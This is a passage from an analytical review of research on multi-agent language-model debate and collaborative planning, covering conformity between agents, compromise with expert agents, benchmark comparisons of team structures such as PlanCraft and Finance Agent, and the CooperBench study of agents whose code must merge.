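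Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it lowered the accuracy of all ten groups. The largest loss was on MMLU, an easier test related to MMLU-Pro, where a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, but every loss of five points or more occurred in a group with at least one Mistral agent, the weakest of the three models. The largest gain was also on MMLU, where the group with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8% to 63.4%, still below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

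Wynn and colleagues found that more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent shared its answer, which suggests conformity. Promising agents a payoff for each correct answer did not significantly reduce these switches. The study did not test agents revising alone, and some would probably have switched without reading other agents' responses.

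Hao and colleagues tested conformity more directly by controlling how many of an agent's four peers were right. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct agent therefore has little chance of persuading the others, at least when most of the answers they see are wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna report a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. They describe it as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning and adopts its peers' most common answer. However, the rate probably includes agents that already held that answer, because it is only 3 to 16 points below the level of agreement in all six rows of the table. The agreement columns give a safer estimate of conformity. Qwen copies on this test agreed 90% of the time after debate and 82% after revising alone, so reading peers'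 responses added about 8 points.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that this conformity makes teams waste correct answers, but their figures do not fit this claim well. Ministral on GSM-Hard had the lowest conformity rate, 26.5%, but wasted the most correct answers. At least one agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the questions, but the team voted for it on only 20.7%.

Agents may also yield because a wrong argument is convincing. Hao and colleagues paired an agent with one peer that gave a wrong answer, on questions where agents had tended to abandon correct answers. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone, 78% when it came with text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing, and 87% when it came with a plausible wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much harder to mislead. It adopted 20% of the answers that came alone and 12% of those with text that only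 looked like reasoning, but 37% of those with a plausible wrong argument.

Making agents more stubborn is therefore a poor remedy. Hao and colleagues identified the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to think more independently. The agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

### Mistakes that copies of one model share

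Peers cannot correct a mistake that they all make. On questions where the copies disagreed, 49% of the GPT-4o agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues' figures imply that roughly half of the team's errors before debate were on questions where all five copies gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to start a debate.

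The best case for debate rests on the fact that different models make more varied mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to judge whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. If each pair had always resolved its disagreements correctly, it would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member. A real debate may achieve only part of this reduction.

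The study compared three sets of debate rules. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned verdict before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, agents revise their answers towards agreement, as in Du and colleagues' procedure. In collaborative debate, agents supply evidence the other missed and concede its correct points, and a program checks that their quotations are exact. The judge was a copy of one of the debaters.

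The F2 score penalises missed errors more heavily than false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0, competitive debate 62.1, consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and collaborative debate 83.5. Competing agents misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims to win over the judge. Consensus-seeking agents settled their disagreements with little regard for who was right.

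Collaborative debate's gain of 2.6 points is modest, but it seems to come from the exchange between the models. Repeatedly sampling both models and taking a vote levelled off at a lower score, even with 28 model calls. Most of the gain came from a task where the models had to check GPT-4's verdicts on whether the evidence supported a claim. On this task, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.7 alone and Llama 82.3, and they scored 85.1 together.

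Chen and colleagues show that debate can beat voting when both use equal resources, although the quotation check may explain part of the advantage. The partner model also matters. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral-Small, collaborative debate scored 79.4, slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone.

### Compromise with the agent that knows best

A team can also lose a correct view without anyone arguing persuasively against it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four agents discuss a problem freely for four rounds before a final vote. In one task, they rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent receives information from NASA's expert ranking. The score is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better.

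The expert alone had an error of 14.8. Teams told who the expert was had an error of 25.4, no better than the 25.1 of teams that were not told. When all four agents had the expert information, the error was 16.2, so discussion itself added little error. The agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

The transcripts show teams losing the expertise through compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heating unit was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Across the Moon discussions, more compromise was associated with a larger gap between team and expert (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation was 0.69 in a task about a student election, but it was not statistically significant in a third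 task.

A further experiment suggests that compromise itself does harm, and isn't only a sign of a difficult disagreement. Telling agents to copy the expert exactly reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert's own error was 13.6, so the prompt closed two thirds of the gap, but it made discussion nearly pointless. The habit of compromise did protect teams from sabotage, since they did hardly any worse when one member was told to sabotage the ranking.

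Pappu and colleagues also report losses of up to 41.1% on standard tests, measured against a hypothetical team that gets a question right whenever any member does. The largest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the team scored 28% and its best member, GPT-5, scored 29% alone. A vote without discussion scored only 14%, because three weaker models could outvote GPT-5. A debate following Du and colleagues' procedure scored 26%. These figures are imprecise because each test had only 100 questions, but debate beat the vote on all five tests, by 4 to 12 points.

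The Moon task cannot show whether compromise also makes plans incoherent, because any order of the 15 items is a valid ranking. Moving the heater to eighth place makes the ranking worse, but it is still a ranking. Compromise on some parts of a plan, such as how many hours to spend on testing, likewise leaves the plan coherent, but compromise on a file format can make it incoherent.

Suppose one agent wants to move a program's writer and reader to a new format, and another wants to leave both as they are. If they compromise by changing the writer now and the reader later, the program cannot read the files it writes until the second change. That plan is incoherent even if every agent carries out its part as agreed. The agents' plans would diverge if, for example, they agreed to "use the new format where practical" and each interpreted that differently. These experiments give evidence that compromise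 can lead to worse decisions. Compromise may plausibly also lead to incoherent or divergent plans, but the experiments did not test this.

### When critique should raise accuracy

Some arithmetic helps explain the mixed results. Suppose a share p of the agents are right before an exchange. Each right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability v, and each wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability r. The expected share of right agents afterwards is p(1−v) + (1−p)r, which is higher than p only if p is below r/(r+v).

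For Qwen on GSM-Hard, an exchange corrected 18.8% of wrong agents (r) and misled 6.9% of right ones (v), so it should help as long as fewer than 73% of the agents are already right. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, r was 15.8% and v was 21.4%, which puts the threshold at 42%. Since 46% of Llama's agents were right at the start, the exchange should have made them slightly less accurate. Even when r is higher than v, an exchange may not help if most agents are right to begin with. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, r was 18.9% and v was 12.9%, but 57% of the agents were already right and the threshold was 59%, so they had almost nothing to gain.

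Debate therefore helps good agents only if they are especially good at judging arguments. Because r and v also include changes that agents would make without any peers, an exchange that passes this test may still be no better than having each agent revise alone.

The largest reported gains come from a task in which agents can check arguments. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. The standard team combined GPT-5 nano with two weaker models, one Qwen and one Gemini. After proposing full solutions, the agents debated one player at a time and could revise their answers about that player before moving on. After one pass through the players, they voted on each player's role.

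The share of puzzles the team fully solved rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The agents did critique one another, but it is unclear how much the critique contributed, because the main comparison is between results before and after it, without a control in which agents reworked the puzzle alone. A stronger model, GPT-5, also broke ties in the vote.

The transcripts give better evidence about what agents do with criticism. Agents almost always ended up right about a player when most of their team was right, but an agent in a wrong majority rarely switched to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34% of the time and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 4% in one team. These switches had the strongest association with solving more of the puzzle.

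Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the agents' first proposals was the best predictor of success. A second pass through the players and visible confidence scores made no significant difference. Larger teams did better, but the researchers enlarged the team by adding the strongest agent, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of size.

Debate hurt all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, possibly because its answers are harder to prove than those of the puzzles. One question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". An agent can defend either answer, but it cannot prove its choice the way it can prove that a knight's statement contradicts another statement.

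Debate is most likely to improve accuracy when agents make different mistakes, at least one of them finds the right answer or an important part of it, and the others can check the argument for it. The agents also need a budget large enough to read one another's arguments and still reason about the question. Mixing strong and weak agents can help or hurt. On Humanity's Last Exam, weaker agents seem to have followed GPT-5 often enough for debate to beat a vote, but in Wynn and colleagues' study, the accuracy of a group of two Mistral agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent fell from 65.8% to 58.8% on MMLU. In both cases, the strongest model alone would have done at least as well as the debate.

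### Why a correct answer says little about a plan

The logic puzzles come closest to planning because the parts of a solution depend on one another. After debate, the average agent solved 77.1% of the four-player puzzles, but the team solved only 69.3%. Voting separately on each player's role may explain the gap, because it can produce a solution that no agent proposed, as the vote on the writer, reader and converter did. Two weak agents outvoting a strong one would also lower the team's score, and the totals don't show which happened.

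Agents' stated agreement is also an unreliable guide to whether they change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested more recent models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions without right answers. Two or three agents replied to one another for four or five turns. Agents told to be friendly strongly agreed with a peer's message 71% to 96% of the time, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to be hostile. Yet agents' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the team.

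Many of these agents probably agreed from the start and had no reason to change. But agents rarely changed their choice even when Qian secretly told their partners to oppose their view. They did so in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. In 20 sampled turns from debates between different models, an agent strongly agreed with an objection to its own position, but it changed its choice in only about half of them. An agent can accept a criticism and still have other reasons for its view, but a teammate who reads "I strongly agree" may expect a change of plan.

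These agents switched choices in only 4% to 5% of turns in two-member debates. If agents gave up their plans in 5% of turns, a pair that started with different plans would still disagree after four turns about 81% of the time. Pairs that disagree may switch more readily than this average suggests. Still, for such agents, endlessly swapping plans looks like a smaller risk than failing to agree on one.

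Scoring exam questions by the majority's answer hides the risk posed by agents who still disagree. After debate, Qwen's teams on GSM-Hard had an agreement level of 83.5%, so one or two of the ten agents usually still held another answer. If the agents were choosing a file format for a program they were writing together, that much disagreement would be enough to break it.

Copying the majority is a fault when the majority is wrong about a fact, but it is useful in planning when a team needs to pick one of two equally good formats. In four of the six rows of the table, debate left agents in clearly closer agreement than revising alone did. Ministral on GSM-Hard is the only clear case among these experiments in which debate left agents further apart, with agreement of 42% after debate and 55% after revising alone. Formatting failures may have contributed. These agents disagreed only about a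 number and did not have to act on their answers, so the experiment could not show whether their actions would have been compatible.

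## Comparisons of debate with other ways of planning a task

In several studies, agents plan a task, carry it out and receive a score for the result, which is closer to real planning than answering exam questions. These studies can show whether teams that plan by discussion get more done than a single agent or a team with an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. None of them compares the agents' plans before and after a debate to see whether they fit together better or worse.

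### Planning by group discussion

In *MultiAgentBench*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested teams of agents on six kinds of task, including writing research proposals, building in the video game Minecraft and diagnosing faults in a database. They arranged the teams in four structures. In a star, one planner divides up the task and instructs the other agents. In a tree, a chief planner instructs lower-level planners, which instruct the rest. In a graph, there is no planner and the agents message one another directly. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next.

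One experiment compared four ways for the planner in a star network to make its plan. In the first three, the planner wrote the plan straight from the instructions, reasoned step by step first, or predicted what each job would produce and learned from comparing the prediction with the result. In the fourth, group discussion, several agents pooled their ideas and constraints to refine the plan. The description of this method doesn't mention criticism, so the experiment tests planning by discussion in general rather than mutual critique.

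Each agent received the profile of a real researcher, and the team had to write a research proposal answering five questions, such as what the problem is and why nobody has solved it. Group discussion scored worst on every metric. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best proposals. The predict-and-compare method produced proposals that were nearly as good, and it scored highest on coordination.

This is weaker evidence against planning by committee than it looks, because the metrics are weak. A language model graded the proposals for innovation, safety and feasibility. A language model also decided which milestones a team had reached and which agents had contributed to each. If there are M milestones and N agents, and agent j contributed to n_j milestones, the team's milestone score is the sum of all the n_j divided by N × M. The score therefore depends as much on how many agents contribute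 to each milestone as on how many milestones the team reaches. Five agents who reach all ten milestones score 100% if every agent contributes to every milestone, but only 20% if they divide the work so that each milestone has one contributor.

The coordination score is the average of two grades, one for communication and one for planning, that a model gives on a five-point scale after reading the team's messages and plans. Zhu and colleagues compared these grades with human ones only in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. People gave GPT-4o-mini 3.61 for communication and the smallest Llama model 2.62, while the grading model gave both 3.00. A high coordination score also doesn't guarantee a working plan. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, but a task score of 0.21 out of 100.

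Zhu and colleagues suggest that group discussion did badly "possibly because an overly large planning group hinders effectiveness". This is a conjecture, since the comparison did not vary the size of the planning group. In a separate experiment, also on research proposals, they varied the size of the whole team from one agent to seven. The milestone score fell as the team grew, which the score's formula would tend to cause by itself, but the quality of the proposals rose gradually. This result gives little support to the idea that having too many agents makes a proposal worse.

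The Minecraft result is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on ten building tasks and varied the maximum number of iterations, or cycles of planning and acting. Scores rose up to 7 iterations and fell sharply at 10. They suggest that long interactions may add communication overhead or lead agents to issue conflicting directives. Conflicting directives would be a form of plan divergence, but they did not count them. The task score also recovered at 20 iterations, where the longer interaction should have made conflicts worse. The drop at 10 could be noise, since there were only ten tasks.

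The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison of planning methods covers only one task. Like the Moon ranking, a research proposal is an easy test of coherence, because agents that disagree about its method can still produce one.

### Debating teams on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, which includes a team that really debates. Its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The paper compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them against each other. A centralised team has an orchestrator and three other agents. A decentralised team has no orchestrator and makes decisions by debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets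 the other agents exchange some messages.

In the decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to three steps of reasoning or tool use, and the agents then challenge and answer one another until they reach a consensus or vote. This is mutual critique during a task, but only the final result is scored. The table gives average success rates and each team's change relative to the single agent.

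| Benchmark | One agent | Debating team | Change, debating | Change, centralised | Change, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 60.9% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 49.4% | −5.4% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
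| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 32.2% | −6.5% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 33.2% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues give no Terminal-Bench average for the debating team, so the figure here is the mean of their results for individual models. The changes are relative, so the 9.2% gain on web research is only 2.9 percentage points. The small losses on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench may be due to chance, since each model attempted only 20 tasks on each benchmark and its score could easily be off by 20 points.

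Debating teams did much better than single agents on Finance Agent and much worse on PlanCraft. Across all the benchmarks, these differences nearly cancel out, with debating teams succeeding 47.7% of the time and single agents 46.6%. Debate compares better with other ways of running a team, beating the independent team on five benchmarks and the centralised team on four, including PlanCraft.

*ForestBench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared six team methods on 844 problems, more than half of them reasoning questions. Debate had the highest accuracy, 56.9% against 53.1% to 55.1% for the others, but also used the most tokens. Averaged over the methods, teams scored lower than one agent reasoning step by step, by 0.2 points with DeepSeek-V4, 3.9 points with GPT-5.5 and 6.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *ForestBench* also scores how closely a team's pattern of messages resembles patterns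 that led to correct answers, but messages that fit such a pattern can still contain incompatible plans.

### What went wrong in PlanCraft

PlanCraft is the most relevant of the six benchmarks because the steps in its tasks depend on one another. An agent has an inventory of materials and must craft a given item within a limited number of steps. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a single agent makes a diorite wall. It looks up the recipe, which needs six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid, moves the diorite to the crafting grid, and crafts the wall.

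A centralised team split a crafting task among three agents. The first researched the recipe, the second checked the inventory, and the third did the crafting. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The split clearly wasted effort, but it involved no debate. It doesn't show plan divergence either, because the agents' jobs were compatible and only one of them changed anything.

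The paper gives two different PlanCraft averages for the debating team, 0.332 in the main results and 0.282 in a later passage. The first must be right, because the reported 41.5% drop matches a fall from 0.568 to 0.332, and 0.282 is the centralised team's average.

Kim and colleagues blame the loss on a fixed token budget. They argue that an agent working through a long chain of constraints spends most of its tokens on reasoning, and messages then use some of what is left. They report that all teams had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Debating teams took 26.1 turns on average and single agents took 7.2, which would leave about 184 tokens per turn in a debate and 667 for an agent working alone. The short turns in a debate could ruin a plan even if the agents didn't disagree.

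However, the budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues' figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that debating teams used about 2.9 times as many tokens as single agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, make the related criticism that the study reports matched averages but describes no token limit enforced on each attempt. If debating teams did use more tokens, a shortage of tokens can't explain their loss. They may instead have lost because a debating agent had to stop after three steps, while a single agent could take ten in a row. Three steps may be too few to make an item that requires other items first.

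The independent teams give the best reason to doubt that critique was the main problem. Their agents exchanged no messages, so critique can't explain why they succeeded only 17.0% of the time. Debating teams succeeded nearly twice as often, but they also took more than twice as many turns, so the difference isn't a clean estimate of the effect of debate. The independent teams' final step may also have lowered their success rate, since joining three sets of crafting instructions together is a poor way to make one plan.

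### Contradictions and coordination failures

Kim and colleagues also sorted errors by type, which gives some idea of whether debating agents interfered with one another. In a logical contradiction, an agent asserts and denies the same thing or draws a conclusion that violates its own premises. The rate of these errors was 12.3% to 18.7% at baseline, 16.8% in independent teams, 11.5% in debating teams and 9.1% in centralised teams. Agents in debating teams were also less likely to forget information established earlier, at 11.2% compared with 24.1% in independent teams. Both results favour debate, but they concern consistency within one agent's reasoning, not between several agents' plans.

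The type of failure closest to plan divergence is coordination failure, which covers misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents losing track of the shared state of the task. Its rate was 3.2% in debating teams, 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. If these are shares of attempts, and PlanCraft was typical, coordination failures would account for about 3 of the 24 percentage points that debating teams lost there. Kim and colleagues don't break the rates down by benchmark, so coordination failures may have been much more common on PlanCraft than average.

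The category also leaves out incompatible plans made by agents that never communicate. Such agents can easily make incompatible plans, but independent teams have a coordination failure rate of zero because they have no messages to misread. Researchers using a control group without debate would have to count these clashes.

Another measure does compare agents with one another. It is the share of text in which different agents contradict each other, which was 8.1% in failed attempts and 2.3% in successful ones. A program labels two statements contradictory if their similarity in meaning, scored automatically, falls below a threshold. But statements about different parts of a job, such as "the recipe needs six diorite" and "the furnace is empty", can be dissimilar without conflicting. Even if the labels are accurate, hard tasks may cause both disagreement and failure.

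Kim and colleagues' best-known figures are for "error amplification", which they put at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for debating teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. They define it as the extra work caused by coordination failures, which is an odd definition because the independent teams supposedly didn't coordinate. In their regression, neither error amplification (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) significantly predicted success, but its interaction with the single agent's score did. Because the measure has one fixed value per team structure, it can't explain why the same debating team did so well on Finance Agent and so badly on PlanCraft.

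### Tasks that divide easily, and the 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues explain that contrast mainly by decomposability, or how easily a task divides into parts that agents can work on separately. In a financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the result of the one before.

This is plausible, and the Finance Agent results support it. Independent teams, which exchanged no messages, gained 57%, or about 20 percentage points. Debating teams gained 26 points, so most of their benefit probably came from having three agents search in parallel. At most, about 6 points came from debate, in which the agents read and challenged one another's findings.

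The study does not measure decomposability separately, however. It gives each benchmark a complexity score, but Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score, 0.41 and 0.42. The score also takes into account how much teams lost on the benchmark, so it cannot be used as an independent test. Kim and colleagues arrived at decomposability as an explanation after seeing which benchmarks teams did well on.

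Kim and colleagues also offer a rule that doesn't depend on judging a task's structure. Teams should help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. They reason that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. In their regression, adding agents has a small positive effect of 0.040, which shrinks by 0.236 for each standard deviation increase in the single agent's score. The effect reaches zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations, which they convert to roughly 45%.

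The exact threshold is uncertain. The effect of 0.040 is not significantly different from zero, and the interaction is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The finding that holds up is that teams succeed more often on tasks where single agents also succeed more often. Kim and colleagues cite this as support for the threshold, but it would be true even if working in a team never helped or hurt performance.

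The rule correctly predicts whether debate helps or hurts on four of the six benchmarks. It is wrong about Workbench, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and debate still helped slightly, and about Terminal-Bench, where they succeeded 34.4% of the time and debate hurt slightly. For individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it correctly predicts the effect of debate in 11 of 14 cases, excluding three ties and one model that scored exactly 45%. The original validation reported 15 correct predictions out of 16, but it compared the single agent with whichever of the four team structures did best.

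Yang and Shi show that part of this success may be a statistical artefact. Suppose a model succeeds half the time both alone and in a team. On one set of 20 tasks it might score 60% alone by luck, so the team seems to lower its score by 10 points. On another set it might score 40% alone by bad luck, so the team seems to raise its score by 10 points. When such results are plotted together, teams seem to help weak agents and harm strong ones, even though the team has no effect.

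Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service tasks, where an agent has to follow a company's policy while talking to a simulated customer. Their team had an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, and did not debate. Thirteen combinations of model and type of service passed their technical checks. In ten of them, the single agent scored clearly above the 45% threshold, and the team did worse in all ten, as the rule predicted. In two, the single agent scored clearly below the threshold, and the team lost by 13 and 22 points although the rule predicted it would help. In the last, the single agent scored close to 45% and the team tied with it. Two cases are few, and the orchestrator was handicapped because it could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools. Still, a low single-agent score was clearly not enough to make a team worthwhile.

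For a developer deciding whether agents should debate a plan, the task's structure is probably a better guide than the threshold. The PlanCraft evidence is also ageing, since the strongest models tested on it were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models, including GPT-5.2, on web research, and debating teams beat the single agent with all three. However, they report no PlanCraft results for these models.

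### Adding critique to a planner, or taking it away

Several studies from 2026 add critique or feedback to a planning system or remove it. The critic is usually the planner itself or a component with a fixed role, rather than another agent with a rival plan.

Two studies that measure final success suggest that feedback helps when it identifies a specific fault or constraint. *M-Plan* (2026) tested a planning system on problems written in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each action requires and changes, so that a program can check a plan. The full system solved 52.8% of the problems using the model Qwen3-32B, and it solved fewer without the part that refines draft plans. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) describes a team of agents that selects among candidate plans and turns the lessons of one round into constraints on the next. The full system beat versions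 without these features by up to 15% on a test that requires searching for several linked facts.

Several agents can plan better than one. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) describes a hierarchy of agents that divides up a job for several robots and succeeds about 84% of the time. Success fell to 25% when a single agent replaced the hierarchy, and to 47% when the hierarchy stayed but could no longer use feedback to improve its prompts. This fits Kim and colleagues' account of decomposability, since the work of several robots divides more naturally than crafting one wall. The agents in the hierarchy don't debate, so the gain comes from dividing the work and learning from errors.

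Yang and Shi found no such benefit from self-criticism. They built a single agent that drafts each action, checks the draft against the company's policy and then revises it. In one set of telecom conversations, the agent changed its draft in more than half of its turns and succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 34.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model. In two other comparisons, the self-critical agent scored 45.3% against the ordinary agent's 42.7%, and 27.3% against 32.7%. None of these differences is statistically clear, and the self-critical agent used about five times as many tokens. It could criticise only its own drafts, so a second agent with different information might have done better.

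Researchers may also limit what a critic can report. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes a method in which a model drafts a plan and criticises it for up to three rounds. The critic may report only faults that a program could check, such as unknown names, arguments in the wrong order and formatting errors, because models are unreliable judges of whether their own plans make sense. If one agent were building an exporter and another an importer, such a critic would catch a misspelled field name but might miss that the two halves expect different date formats.

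One of these studies does come close to measuring plan coherence. Yang and Shi checked whether the database agent could carry out the orchestrator's orders to change a record or setting. Of 2,744 such orders, only 25% went through as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, and 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs, though the database agent corrected both kinds of error. It refused or diverted another 41%. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the tool descriptions, 13 of 18 orders went through as written. A lack of shared information was enough to make one agent's plan unworkable for another, even without debate.

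A similar check would suit a debating team in PlanCraft. After each round, a researcher could privately ask every agent for its next moves and have a program test whether the shared inventory has enough materials for all of them. If one agent wants six blocks of diorite for a wall and another wants the same six for stairs, their plans conflict, even if both have agreed to "use the diorite efficiently".

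## Benchmarks in which agents build parts that must fit together

A program can check whether two agents' crafting moves are compatible, and it can check code in much the same way by merging the agents' work and testing the result. CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues, tests code this way, so its scores depend directly on whether the agents' parts fit together. However, the agents are not told to debate, so the results may not apply to agents that critique one another's plans.

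### Two features in one library

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. The researchers wrote small features in groups, each for a single version of a library, and tests for each feature. A task takes two features from one group and gives one to each agent, so a group of six features yields 15 tasks. For every group, the researchers wrote a single solution that passes all the tests, which proves that the features can coexist. But in 77.3% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

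Each agent works in its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's assignment or edits. It can take up to 100 actions and can send messages, which appear in the partner's prompt at the next step. A script then merges the two sets of changes. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce code that passes the tests, the script tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

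Pairs of agents succeeded roughly half as often as one agent building both features. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 48% for a single GPT-5 agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 47% for a single Claude agent.

Weak coding can't explain this gap, because the single agent had to write the same two features. Khatua and colleagues added two more checks in the version they presented at a conference in October 2026. First, they looked at tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, and the best models still failed as a pair about half the time. Some of those failures may be bad luck, since an agent that writes a feature correctly once can get it wrong the next time. Second, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents, so dividing the work doesn't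 make the tasks impossible.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, part of this fall may have come from having more features that could fail. When each feature works 83% of the time, all of them will work 69% of the time with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The observed rates for three and four agents are lower than that, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another. The experiment didn't test a single agent writing three or four features, which would have been a useful comparison.

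### What messages improved

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without the message tool. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not significantly change any model's success rate. The table shows the share of tasks that passed all the tests after an ordinary merge alone and after all three merge steps.

| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | All merge steps, no messages | All merge steps, messages |
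|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

With an ordinary merge, messages helped GPT-5 by 6.5 points and Claude by 4.5. The advantage disappeared when the script could repair conflicts, apparently because it repaired many that messages would have prevented. The finding that messages don't help therefore depends partly on these repairs, and a team whose tools reject every conflict might well benefit from messages.

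Still, about 72% of GPT-5's tasks failed after all three merge steps, with or without messages, so avoiding conflicts was not enough. Messages also took up as much as 20% of an agent's steps.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents settled where to edit (spatial coordination) but neglected what the code should do (semantic coordination). Their evidence for the distinction is good, but the prompt may have caused some of the imbalance. It included instructions to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and divide shared files into sections that don't overlap, but no comparable instruction to agree on default values or on how functions should behave. Agents that discussed line numbers at length were following the prompt. The researchers revised the prompt several times and saw only marginal improvement, but their revisions also mostly addressed edit conflicts.

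### Three thousand words and one wrong default

One failed task shows that agents can agree on where their edits go and still leave other details unsettled. The task involved a function in Jinja, a library that fills in templates, for example to make web pages. The function groups a list by some attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The setting had to be off by default, like the equivalent setting in Jinja's sorting function. Agent 2 had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same short list at the top of the function, so separate edits there would conflict.

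The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They identified lines 1161 to 1230 as the shared region, agreed that agent 1 would edit it first, and worked out exactly where agent 2's setting would go. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 put both settings in its own version of the function. But it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, and agent 1 did not correct it. Khatua and colleagues argue that one message telling agent 2 to keep `case_sensitive` off if it had to include it would have prevented the failure.

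Their account of the case first describes both agents as adding both settings, but then shows agent 1 adding only its own. It shows the wrong default only in agent 2's status message and doesn't include the corresponding line of agent 2's code.

Agent 1 had enough information to catch the mistake, since it knew the correct default and had received a message stating the wrong one. If agent 1 had been responsible for finding faults in its partner's proposal, it could plausibly have saved the task, provided that the critique covered the values in the code as well as the line numbers.

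### How the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read failed runs to define ten symptoms of poor coordination, then had GPT-5 label the failed runs of all five models. Human experts agreed with the labels on 48 of 50 runs.

| Symptom | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents write the same thing, and one version overwrites details of the other | 33.2% |
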